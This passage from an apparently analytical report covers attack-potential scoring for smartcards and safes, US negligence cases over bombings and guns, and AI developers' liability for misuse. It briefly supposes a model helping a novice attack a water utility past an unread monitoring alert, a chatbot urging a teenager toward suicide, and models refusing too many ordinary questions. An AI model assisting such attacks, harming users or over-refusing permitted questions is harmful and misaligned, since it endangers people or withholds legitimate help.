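By definition, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings as a manual describes, while an expert can turn a newly published paper into a working attack or invent a new one. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000 and bespoke equipment over €200,000.

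The total for the easiest attack determines the product's rating:

- **0–15 points:** no rating.
- **16–20:** the product resists attackers with "Basic" attack potential.
- **21–24:** "Enhanced-Basic".
- **25–30:** "Moderate".
- **31 or more:** "High".

The rating is automatically High if any factor is "not practical", meaning that the attack could not succeed in time to be useful. That time limit depends on how the card works. A week is too long to extract a key if the bank cancels lost cards within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be useful if every card contains the same master key.

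Laboratories sometimes speed up their work by testing special samples with some protections switched off. They then score the attack twice, once as an outsider would have to carry it out and once with the special samples. The second score includes up to nine extra points, depending on how closely the manufacturer guards the samples. Laboratories usually use the lower total. This lets testers learn more in less time without assuming that every attacker has such samples.

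Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a card, so they have to estimate longer attack times from measurements. The manufacturer can challenge the score, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

### Adding an AI assistant

Suppose an attacker wants to extract the secret key from a payment card. A laser pulse at the right moment makes the chip miscalculate, and the attacker can work out the key by comparing its correct and faulty outputs. The table gives scores for this invented attack, first without AI and then with an AI assistant that helps the attacker plan the experiments, write the software and interpret the results.

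| Factor | Identification, no AI | Identification, with AI | Exploitation, no AI | Exploitation, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 (over a month) | **3** (under a month) | 6 (under a month) | **4** (under a week) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | **2** (proficient) | 4 (expert) | **2** (proficient) |
| Knowledge | 2 (restricted) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 2 (under 100 cards) | 2 | 0 (under 10 cards) | 0 |
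| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 3 | 4 (specialised) | 4 |
| Total | 17 | **12** | 14 | **10** |

Without AI the attack scores 31 points, so the card just qualifies as High. With AI it scores 22, which makes the card Enhanced-Basic, two bands lower. Saving time alone would lower the score to 27 and needing less expertise alone would lower it to 26, and either would make the card Moderate. A card that started with 40 points would lose the same nine points and still be High, so the effect of AI on a rating depends on how far the original score is above the threshold as well as on how much the assistant helps.

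The assistant itself adds no points. ENISA counts online services as equipment, but a subscription to the assistant would normally cost far less than €10,000. The laboratory scores only the most demanding equipment, which here is the laser.

The size of the change is an assumption. Operating complicated equipment can be enough to make someone an expert under ENISA's definition, and on-screen advice may not replace hands-on practice. Better advice also wouldn't reduce the 11 points for knowledge, sample cards and equipment. Those points alone would be too few for any rating, but ENISA says an attack requiring bespoke equipment should normally rate at least Moderate.

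Software has less of this protection. If an attacker needs only public information, one copy of the product and an ordinary computer, those three factors add up to just three points, and the rest of the score comes from time and expertise. Outside the smartcard field, the general Common Criteria method gives elapsed time alone up to 19 points, according to *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips. AI could probably lower scores most for products whose scores depend mainly on time and expertise.

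Certification bodies have started to discuss AI, but specific guidance on scoring an attacker who uses it is hard to find. The programme of the 2026 Common Criteria conference in Rome (ICCC, 2026) included a talk from Italy's cybersecurity agency on rethinking certification in the AI era and a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI. *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (ICCC, 2026), the abstract of a German laboratory's session on using AI in its own work, notes the high demands on reproducibility. These can be hard to meet with a tool that may give different answers to the same question. QIMA, a testing company, says that AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities and other new tools are making attacks easier for people of moderate ability. This is an opinion without measurements, but it suggests that the points for expertise are the first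 to reconsider.

### Attacks that nobody tried

The five factors make it possible to compare very different attacks, and other schemes have adopted them, including PSA Certified (2025), which certifies chips. But a laboratory can score only the attacks it thinks of. Let S be the lowest score among the attacks it considered and R the lowest among all possible attacks. Then

R ≤ S

Discovering another attack can lower the certified score but never raise it. The safe in the earlier example scored 90 units, but if a burglar could get in with a different attack that scores 40, its true resistance would be 40. The European safe test does not allow lock picking, and the lock needs a separate certificate.

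ENISA requires laboratories to consider a catalogue of known smartcard attacks, warns that the list is not exhaustive and encourages them to look for new ones. This narrows the gap between R and S, but nobody knows by how much. Practised testers make a known attack look easier than it would be for most criminals. An attack they miss makes the product look safer than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

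The score also reflects little of how far the damage could spread. GlobalPlatform points out that losing the key to one connected device is catastrophic only if the attacker then finds an easy way to get keys from others. ENISA's exploitation phase partly accounts for this, because a published script makes the second attack easier. ENISA's scheme gives no exploitation points when the first attack reveals a master key shared by every card. But an attack can score the same 22 points whether it lets the attacker rob one cardholder or shut down a city's electricity. GlobalPlatform adds that evaluators have not really considered attacks made up of several parts.

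### Ratings that go out of date

A safe can become less resistant to attack as tools improve, even if the safe itself doesn't change. CEN found that many of the attack tools listed in EN 1143-1 had not changed since the first edition, so its 2017 draft updated them and added new ones. As a result, safes tested under earlier editions usually count as less secure than new safes of the same grade. Anonymised data similarly becomes less secure when a new model makes it easier to identify people.

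Smartcards have the same problem. Erik Poll of Radboud University warns in *Attacking smartcards* that criminals may now be able to break ten-year-old cards easily. ENISA says its tables of equipment need revising from time to time as computers get faster and tools get cheaper. Manufacturers often cannot update a card once it has been issued, although banks and other issuers normally replace each generation within three to five years. Connected devices receive regular updates, which can fix a weakness but also mean that the device in use is no longer exactly the one the laboratory tested. Anyone who measures the hours needed to defeat an AI model's safeguards has to account for both improving attackers and developers' changes to the model.

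ESSA recommends rechecking standards based on tool scores every few years. That corrects the grades of new safes, but older safes remain in use. EN 1143-1 requires each safe to have a permanent metal plate inside showing its grade and year of manufacture, so an owner can at least see how old the rating is.

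## Bombings, guns and the seller's duty of care

A test of a safe or a smartcard shows how much effort an attacker needs, but not who should pay when an attack succeeds. Bombers and gunmen can rarely pay for the harm they do, so victims often sue the company that made the weapon or the owner who left the building unsecured. American courts have rejected most claims against makers, while claims against whoever controlled the site of the attack have succeeded more often.

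### When one party answers for another's crime

Traditionally, nobody has a legal duty to prevent a stranger's crime, but courts make exceptions. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc*, Judge Russell (1996) described two that Oklahoma recognises. One applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim, as a landlord has with a tenant. The other applies when the defendant's own act created a "recognizable high degree of risk" of someone else's misconduct, which a reasonable person would have taken into account.

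The American Law Institute put the principle more broadly in section 19 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that courts often follow. It says conduct can lack reasonable care because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. For example, a driver who leaves the keys in an unlocked car can be negligent even though a thief was driving when the car hit someone.

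Section 19 concerns only breach, and a claimant who proves breach can still lose. A judge may decide that the defendant owed the victim no duty, which is partly a question of fairness and public policy. The carelessness must also be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning the link between them is not too remote. Lawyers call a later act that breaks this link a superseding or supervening cause. In Oklahoma, a later act breaks the link only if it is independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable.

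Foreseeability matters at each of these stages, but juries normally decide breach and proximate cause, while judges decide duty. A judge can also rule out proximate cause without the jury if no reasonable juror could find it. In the fertiliser cases, judges ruled on both duty and proximate cause.

### The fertiliser cases

On 26 February 1993, terrorists blew up a van in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. They had made the bomb from nitric acid and two fertilisers, ammonium nitrate and urea. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that owned the complex, sued three companies that had allegedly supplied the fertilisers.

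The Port Authority said the companies had neglected a cheap precaution. In 1968 Samuel Porter patented a process for making ammonium nitrate fertiliser impossible to detonate by adding 5 to 10 per cent diammonium phosphate, itself a fertiliser. The extra cost was allegedly nominal, and anyone had been free to use the process since 1985. After protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building in 1970, several states considered requiring such an additive, but manufacturers resisted and the bills failed. Britain and Ireland restricted the fertiliser's composition in 1972 because of terrorist bombings, and Peru banned sales of both products in 1992.

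Judge Roth (1999), writing for the Third Circuit, upheld the dismissal of *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*. The court assumed these allegations were true, so nobody had to prove at trial that the additive worked. Roth held that a company selling a raw material that is not dangerous in itself has no duty to stop a buyer from making something dangerous out of it. The fertiliser could not explode until the bombers mixed it with other chemicals, and by then the makers had no control over it.

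The court also found the bombing unforeseeable. Under New Jersey law, a risk is foreseeable only if a manufacturer could "objectively and reasonably" have anticipated it from the general experience of its industry. The trial judge had thought the 1993 attack no more than "a remote or theoretical possibility", given one accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. Roth agreed, and added that the makers' alleged knowledge of earlier bombings was irrelevant because it showed only what they personally foresaw.

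This is the weakest part of the decision. Several governments had regulated fertiliser because people were making bombs from it, which seems good evidence that a careful manufacturer could have anticipated the misuse. But the makers would probably have won without this part of the decision, at least under New York law. Roth cited an earlier case in which somebody had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer had no duty to switch to a form that was harder to poison, even though the same thing had happened four years before.

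The Port Authority also argued that the makers should have warned distributors to check that buyers had a lawful purpose. The court found no precedent for such a duty and doubted that a warning would have stopped terrorists who had gone to such lengths.

*Gaines-Tabb* arose from the bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, which killed 168 people. The victims said that ICI had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate without an additive and mislabelled it as fertiliser, and that one of the bombers had bought it under a false name from a farmers' cooperative in McPherson, Kansas. They argued that true fertiliser-grade material could not have produced such a blast, and that ICI had practically invited unsophisticated criminals to build a bomb.

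Russell dismissed the claims. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen terrorists using ammonium nitrate somewhere in the United States, but he thought that was too general. ICI had no reason to suspect the cooperative's customers, and it had less cause to expect a bombing than if it had sold, in New York or Washington, a product labelled as explosive. The product might have made the crime easier, but it did not induce anyone to commit it. The victims also claimed that ICI had broken the explosives laws, but federal regulations exempted fertiliser sold for its intended purpose.

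The Tenth Circuit upheld the result in 1998. By the time Roth relied on that decision, two large fertiliser bombs had exploded in American cities within 26 months of each other. Judge Hoeveler, who sat with Roth, agreed with the outcome but warned that both decisions rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the unforeseeability of the crime. He added that experience and the failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties for manufacturers.

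### The warnings about the garage

The Port Authority was also a defendant. In 174 lawsuits, 648 claimants said it should have protected the garage, and they had its own files as evidence.

In 1984 the Port Authority's director reported that Scotland Yard was "appalled" to hear of public parking directly beneath the towers. In July 1985 a consultant, Charles Schnabolk, called an attempted bombing "probable" and urged the agency to improve surveillance and screen vehicles. That November the agency's planning office described how somebody could drive a car bomb into the public parking area and leave by lift before it exploded. The office recommended ending public parking, which took up 400 of the 2,000 spaces. The Port Authority refused within about a month, citing inconvenience and lost revenue. In 1986 another consultant described a scenario in which a driver parks a small delivery truck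 carrying several hundred pounds of explosive on an access ramp and escapes before it goes off. In 1993 the bombers parked a van on a ramp, lit a ten-minute fuse and left.

In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority negligent in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and assigned it 68 per cent of the fault and the terrorists 32 per cent. In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J*, Presiding Justice Lippman (2008) upheld the verdict for an intermediate appeals court. The Port Authority argued that nobody had attacked the complex this way before. Landlords' duties often depend on earlier crimes at the same property, but Lippman held that what matters is "notice, not history". He reasoned that the likelihood of an attack matters less as the possible harm grows, so a landlord cannot wait for a first catastrophe before guarding against one.

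This is close to the Hand formula. Suppose closing the public spaces would have cost $1 million a year and a bomb would do $500 million of harm. The closure would be worth its cost if it removed a yearly risk greater than 1 in 500. In the real case, a former director testified that the lost parking revenue would have been "inconsequential", and the complex earned about $100 million a year in net income. The agency had searched vehicles at random on only seven days in five years.

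The Port Authority also wanted to argue that the bombers would have carried out a similar attack at another time or place. Lippman refused to count this. The trial judge had told jurors to find for the agency if exactly the same explosion would have happened despite the precautions, and an attack on different people elsewhere is not the same explosion. That is fair to the people who were in the building, but it leaves out the harm that precautions shift to others. If nine in ten bombers turned away from the garage would do equal damage elsewhere, closing it would prevent only a tenth as much harm overall, and the threshold in the example would rise to 1 in 50.

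The 68 per cent figure mattered because, under New York law, a defendant with no more than half of the fault generally pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. A defendant with more than half can owe the whole amount, including the terrorists' share. On a $1 million award, a defendant 50 per cent at fault would owe $500,000, while one 68 per cent at fault could owe the full $1 million. Lippman thought the jury could find that the Port Authority's negligence had contributed more to the harm than the bombers had, because the attack depended on the open garage and needed only a rudimentary plan. He did not think the Port Authority morally worse than the bombers. The Port Authority faced up to $100 million in damages to 55 victims, according to *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade ...* (Sebok, 2008).

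New York's highest court reversed the decision in 2011 by four votes to three, as Insurance Journal reported in *Port Authority Cleared of Negligence Claims in '93 WTC Bombing* (2011). In *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig*, Judge Jones (2011) held that the Port Authority had governmental immunity, a defence that a private owner could not have used. A public body that acts as a landlord, for example by repairing stairs, is liable like any other landlord. But the majority regarded counterterrorism at the complex as police protection, and courts do not second-guess how public bodies use limited police resources. The dissenters in *Steering Committee v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (New York Court of Appeals) thought the agency had acted as a commercial landlord and would have upheld the verdict.

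Jones also read the warnings differently. The planning office that described the car bomb had rated the risk in the garage as low. In 1991 another firm scored vulnerable areas from 0 to 350 and gave the public concourse 350 but the garage only 7. Only two of the roughly 350 bomb threats and scares recorded at the complex in ten years involved the garage. The two courts disagreed about whether the 1986 consultant had recommended ending public parking. Knowing about the bombing makes it easy to notice the accurate warnings in a security file and overlook the rest of it.

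### The September 2001 hijackings

In September 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, allowed victims of the September 2001 attacks to continue their negligence claims against airlines, airport security companies and the owners and operators of the World Trade Center. He also let claims continue against Boeing over cockpit doors that allegedly failed to keep the hijackers out.

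The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground and could not have foreseen that hijackers would fly airliners into buildings. Hellerstein accepted that terrorists might never have done this before, but the exact method did not have to be foreseeable. Airlines screened passengers partly to prevent hijackings, and they could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people below. The claims against the World Trade Center's owners and operators concerned fire safety and evacuation, so the relevant danger was a large fire in a skyscraper, however it started.

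How a judge describes the event can therefore decide the case. Russell asked whether ICI could have foreseen a terrorist buying its product at a farm cooperative and destroying a federal building. If he had asked only whether someone might use explosive-grade ammonium nitrate in a bomb, the answer would probably have been yes, judging by his own account of the evidence. Section 19 does not specify how general the description should be. Hellerstein's broader approach was also easier to justify because airlines and their contractors had taken on the job of stopping hijackers.

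His ruling only allowed the claims to proceed. Most victims' families used a federal compensation fund instead of suing, and the death and injury lawsuits settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent.

### Guns

Gun makers cannot easily argue that shootings are unforeseeable. They have instead argued that they do not control who ends up with a gun, and for the last two decades a federal statute has also protected them.

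In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, victims' relatives and one survivor argued that gun manufacturers had oversupplied states where gun laws were weak and failed to supervise dealers, which let guns reach criminals in New York. In 1999 a federal jury in Brooklyn found 15 of 25 manufacturers negligent but awarded damages against only three. The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers owed a duty under state law. In 2001 the state court answered that, on these facts, they did not.

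The judges worried that a duty would expose gun makers to claims from thousands of people with whom they had no relationship. A gun used in a crime had usually passed from its maker to a licensed distributor and then to a shop, and often through later owners or a thief. The claimants had not shown that the makers knew which dealers were supplying criminals. The court left open whether stronger evidence could create a duty.

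Victims had also tried to avoid having to prove a lack of care. One asked the Tenth Circuit (1998) to treat marketing handguns to the general public as an ultrahazardous activity, which would have brought strict liability, but the court refused.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes. Its exceptions include:

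- giving a gun to somebody whom the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously;
- a seller's negligence per se;
- knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if this was a proximate cause of the harm;
- breach of contract or warranty;
- a defect that causes injury when somebody uses the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, though not if a person fired it deliberately in committing a crime.

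The exception for breaking a sales or marketing law can still lead to large payments. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let relatives of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue the rifle maker Remington over its advertising, under a state law on unfair trade practices. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

Mexico relied on the same exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. It claimed that American manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failing to impose tighter controls, and designing some guns to appeal to drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had deliberately helped. The manufacturers mostly sold to independent distributors, and Mexico had not alleged that they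 treated the bad dealers any differently from the others. Failing to supervise those dealers did not amount to taking part in their crimes. The argument about gun design also failed, because the models that cartels liked were popular with lawful buyers too.

The decision is only a limited guide to negligence, because aiding and abetting requires an intention to help a crime succeed, and a seller can be negligent while hoping that no crime occurs. The Court also did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses.

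### Which facts move courts

The lawsuits over the 1993 bombing are close to a controlled comparison because they all concerned damage from the same bomb. The fertiliser makers won before trial, while the building's owner lost before a jury and avoided liability only because it had immunity. The cases were in different courts and ended at different stages, but the defendants also differed in several ways.

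The warnings the Port Authority received specified the garage, the vehicle and the method. The warning ICI allegedly received was more general. At a symposium in the early 1970s, which employees of its group helped to run, a speaker said that somebody could drive a 20-ton lorry load of ammonium nitrate into a town. The company could learn from this what a criminal might do, but not which customer to refuse. Gun makers likewise know that some dealers supply criminals, but in *Hamilton* it mattered that nobody had shown the makers knew which ones.

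If courts rely on specific warnings, an organisation that studies its risks creates evidence against itself. New York's highest court gave this as a reason for granting public bodies immunity, which it said would encourage them to investigate threats diligently. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a similar worry about AI developers. But immunity is a drastic solution, because it also protects an agency that investigates a danger and then ignores it.

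Control seems to matter even more than warning. The Port Authority could have closed the garage on any day for eight years, whereas a fertiliser maker could do nothing about a bag it had already sold. But control after the sale is not the full explanation, since the makers could have put in an additive before selling the product. A company that keeps running its product as a service, as many AI developers do, would find it harder to argue that it had lost control.

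A precaution's low cost helps a claimant only if the defendant owed a duty. The victims in *Gaines-Tabb* used the reasoning of *Carroll Towing* to argue that ICI should have included an additive. Russell replied that courts mainly use that calculation to decide whether a defendant breached a duty, and he had found no Oklahoma decision using it to create one. The makers would therefore have won even if Porter's additive had cost almost nothing. In the garage case, the landlord's duty was well established, so the low cost of closing 400 spaces mattered a great deal.

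Judges are reluctant to burden a seller whose product has lawful uses. When Congress was drafting the explosives law of 1970, a witness explained that a farmer could buy ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, mix them and blow up a tree stump without a permit. Yet parking garages and airlines are useful too, and their usefulness did not protect their owners from negligence claims. It is more precise to ask whether the precaution would interfere with the lawful use. Closing the garage's public spaces would not have affected tenants' parking. Porter's additive was a fertiliser, so farmers might have lost little if sellers had used it, but the case ended before anyone had to prove this.

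The number of steps between the defendant and the crime matters partly because each step involves someone else who could have prevented it. ICI's product went through a wholesaler and a cooperative before the bombers bought it and mixed it with fuel. A shop assistant who sells a pistol to a customer threatening to shoot a neighbour deals directly with the would-be shooter, and the 2005 Act still allows the neighbour to sue the shop.

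## Negligence claims against AI developers

Unlike a fertiliser maker, a developer that runs an AI model as a service can see a customer's requests and close the account. That should make it easier to sue over misuse, but victims still have to prove duty, breach and causation.

Suppose a man with little programming skill spends six weeks using a commercial model to prepare an attack on a regional water company. In the second week the developer's monitoring software flags his account, but nobody reads the alert. The attack wrecks pumps and leaves a city without safe water for nine days. It causes $300 million in harm to people and property, and local businesses lose another $1.7 billion. The attacker has no money, so the victims sue the developer, which has assets of $5 billion.

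### Duty

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, partly because courts have not settled whether software is a product. Choi notes that in ordinary cases, defendants seldom dispute that they owed a duty of care, but claims by victims of misuse must fall under an exception to the rule that nobody has to prevent a stranger's crime.

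The victims would argue that the developer increased the danger by helping the attacker. The developer could compare itself to a car dealer, who has no duty to check that a buyer holds a driving licence. Some people in the industry think the maker of a general-purpose model should never be liable for its misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that view indefensible but leaves open how far the duty should extend. The unread alert would help the victims because it concerned a particular customer whom the developer could have cut off. The warnings about the garage similarly helped those who sued the Port Authority.

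Even a successful claim might cover little of the loss. Choi notes that courts often refuse to compensate purely economic losses, such as profits lost by someone who suffered no injury or property damage. Under that rule the businesses would recover nothing, and the claim would shrink by 85 per cent. The developer might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubts that the law covers text the model generates.

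### Breach

A court judging the developer's care would compare its staff with others in the same role. Choi suggests that the court might expect someone who designs models to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, but hold someone who cleans training data only to a school or college standard. The court would still not know how many weeks of misuse testing are enough. Choi sees some hope of agreement, because commercial developers are few and use similar methods. However, early AI standards mostly list broad values such as safety and fairness, and the American standards agency leaves the thresholds to "human judgment".

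The unread alert is easier to judge. Suppose reading every such alert within a day would cost $5 million a year. Under the Hand formula, the developer should have taken that precaution if it would have cut the yearly probability of a $2 billion loss by more than 1 in 400. Nobody could prove the size of that reduction, but a court could reason as the judges did in *Patco*, where the bank had accurate risk scores and ignored them.

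### Foreseeability

Choi, like Judge Hellerstein in the September 2001 cases, thinks it is enough that the defendant should have foreseen the general kind of harm. Courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, which suggests that a user who enters malicious prompts could be foreseeable too. A developer has a better defence if somebody retrained the model and it then behaved very differently from the original.

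Developers of autonomous agents may argue instead that nobody could have predicted what an opaque system would do. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) replies that the opacity results from "abstraction choices", because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of understanding and predicting their systems. Abungu argues that they should not escape liability because of unpredictability they created. Courts that use foreseeability to decide duty should therefore ask only whether a broad type of harm was foreseeable, such as an agent physically injuring someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that developers are not liable for freak accidents.

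This argument works best when the developer could have built a more predictable system that did the same job. If nobody knows how to do that, the developer could only choose whether to release the system, and whether releasing it was reasonable is a question of breach. Opacity also matters less in the water case because a person chose the target. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability can hardly call a cyberattack unforeseeable. It could still argue, as ICI did about the farm cooperative, that it had no reason to suspect this customer, but the alert was a reason for suspicion.

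### Causation

The victims must also show that reading the alert would probably have prevented the attack. It would have done so only if closing the account would have kept the man from using this or any comparable model, and if he would have failed without one. If, on the evidence, the first condition is 70 per cent likely and the second 60 per cent, and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 42 per cent. The victims need more than 50 per cent, so they lose even though the developer was careless.

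Causation gets harder for victims to prove as more companies release capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese models anyone can download would match the hacking ability of the company's newest model within 18 months. If he is right, developers will increasingly be able to argue that an attacker would have used another model.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

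Strict liability would remove the need to prove breach. Ramakrishnan objects mainly that it would make developers pay for all the harm their models enable, although they collect only part of the benefit. A model might, for example, teach programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable just because the model taught effectively.

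Suppose a programming feature earns its developer $20 million a year and is worth $100 million a year to users and others beyond what they pay for it. Criminals use it to do $50 million of harm a year, even though the developer takes reasonable care. Society gains $70 million overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $30 million and withdraw the feature. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and keep offering it. If the feature were worth only $10 million to users and others, society would lose $20 million a year. Strict liability would then correctly lead the developer to withdraw the feature, while negligence would do so only if courts found it unreasonable to offer the feature at all.

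The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how large the uncaptured benefits are. Ramakrishnan does not measure them but argues that they are probably large for a technology as general as computers or the internet. Liability has probably forced useful products, including vaccines, off the market. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about a medicine's safe dose might train its model to refuse too many ordinary questions.

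Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has responded that governments should subsidise the forms of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer decides whether its model should give a risky answer, because the developer would receive the same money either way. Ramakrishnan argues that only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would work, and that administering it would take great expertise.

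A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could say which capabilities those are. Running a whole cyberattack without human help seems to qualify, but finding flaws in complicated code is less clear, and defenders need that ability too. Courts would probably also resist such a rule, as the Tenth Circuit did when a victim sued over handguns.

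Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence liability can also overdeter, because trials are expensive and courts make mistakes, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. Early dismissal would protect useful features, but if judges dismissed claims too readily, AI developers could receive much the same protection as fertiliser makers did.

### When the model itself misbehaves

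Requiring plaintiffs to prove carelessness can be unfair when a model does something outrageous. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, Ramakrishnan thinks the family should not have to pay an expert to find out what went wrong in the developer's training or testing. Under the proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", the chatbot's behaviour would be enough for a jury to find the developer negligent, though the jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

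The proposal adapts the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could define a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against what the developer intended.

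The doctrine would help less with misuse, because a model that teaches programming to a future thief has not malfunctioned. In the water case, a jury might find a malfunction if the attacker told the model his plan and it helped anyway. If he disguised the plan as a series of harmless questions, the model may have done what its developer intended, and the victims would have to prove breach in the ordinary way.

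### The case for strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published model bills for state legislatures. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make the developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any of them. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt.

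This avoids some of Ramakrishnan's objections. The bill limits liability mainly by the amount of harm, so courts would not have to decide which hacking skills are abnormally dangerous. The developer in the digital wallet example would owe nothing under the bill. But a developer could still be liable if somebody used a widely beneficial ability to cause a catastrophe.

The institute's most practical argument is that victims cannot prove negligence because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Ramakrishnan expects victims of serious malfunctions to find enough evidence during a lawsuit, and points to what plaintiffs have already alleged about OpenAI. Those suits concern harm to a chatbot's users or their relatives, and the plaintiffs may have records of the conversations. The water company would start with only the damage and perhaps some traces of the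 attack.

A separate bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, addresses this problem more directly. It would classify frontier models as products and require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce relevant records, the court could assume they would have counted against it. A legislature could add this rule to ordinary negligence law without adopting strict liability. The bill itself relies heavily on reasonableness, since courts would have to consider whether the testing was reasonable and whether the safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable ways of getting around them.

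Weil's strongest argument, in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), concerns the risk that remains after all reasonable care. Weil argues that courts deciding negligence claims look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model does harm that current science cannot predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution, and the victim would then lose.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself in court by claiming that its model's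 dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

That is a good answer when the remaining risk makes a release unreasonable, but it does not help people hurt by a release that was reasonable on balance, such as the victims of the $50 million of harm in the programming example. Under negligence, they bear the losses from a release that benefits everyone else. Strict liability would compensate them, but the developer might withdraw the feature. Ramakrishnan accepts that both the law and ordinary morality are deeply divided over when fairness requires compensation without fault, and mostly argues from the effects on society instead.

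### Harms larger than a firm's assets

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence at least gives a company close to bankruptcy a reason to be careful, because care might free it from liability altogether. In one example, a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows its expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming it pays everything it owns if it is liable. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

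| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence: court requires advanced | Developer's cost, negligence: court requires comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | 2,010 | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | **400** | 205 | 200 | 200 |

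Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence it chooses the advanced programme, which is better, if courts accept that as reasonable care. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer chooses the basic one and risks being sued. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. On these figures it does so only for the advanced one, because a developer with the basic programme expects to lose $50 million to lawsuits and will not spend another $190 million on the comprehensive programme to avoid that.

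Weil has proposed combining strict liability with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. By adding punitive damages in smaller cases, courts could charge a developer for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, while it could still pay. For example, if the same kind of failure causes 1,000 minor accidents for every $200 billion catastrophe, a court could add $200 million to the damages for each minor accident. But the court would have to know that ratio, and nobody can measure it before a catastrophe has happened.

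The institute's summary of its catastrophe bill does not mention compulsory insurance, which might not fully cover a catastrophe anyway. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 investor filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

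### Testing and disclosure

Ramakrishnan concedes that liability can discourage developers from testing their models and disclosing what they find, because the findings may become evidence against them, as the Port Authority's security reports did. Careful testing can also show reasonable care, but a test that finds a danger can help victims prove causation and expose the developer to punitive damages. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers have faced much weaker requirements, although some states have begun to require safety disclosures.

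In the water case, the most damaging evidence is an unread alert, which exists only because the developer monitored its customers. A rival that did no monitoring would have produced no such alert. The victims could argue that failing to monitor was itself careless, but they would have to prove what monitoring would have found.

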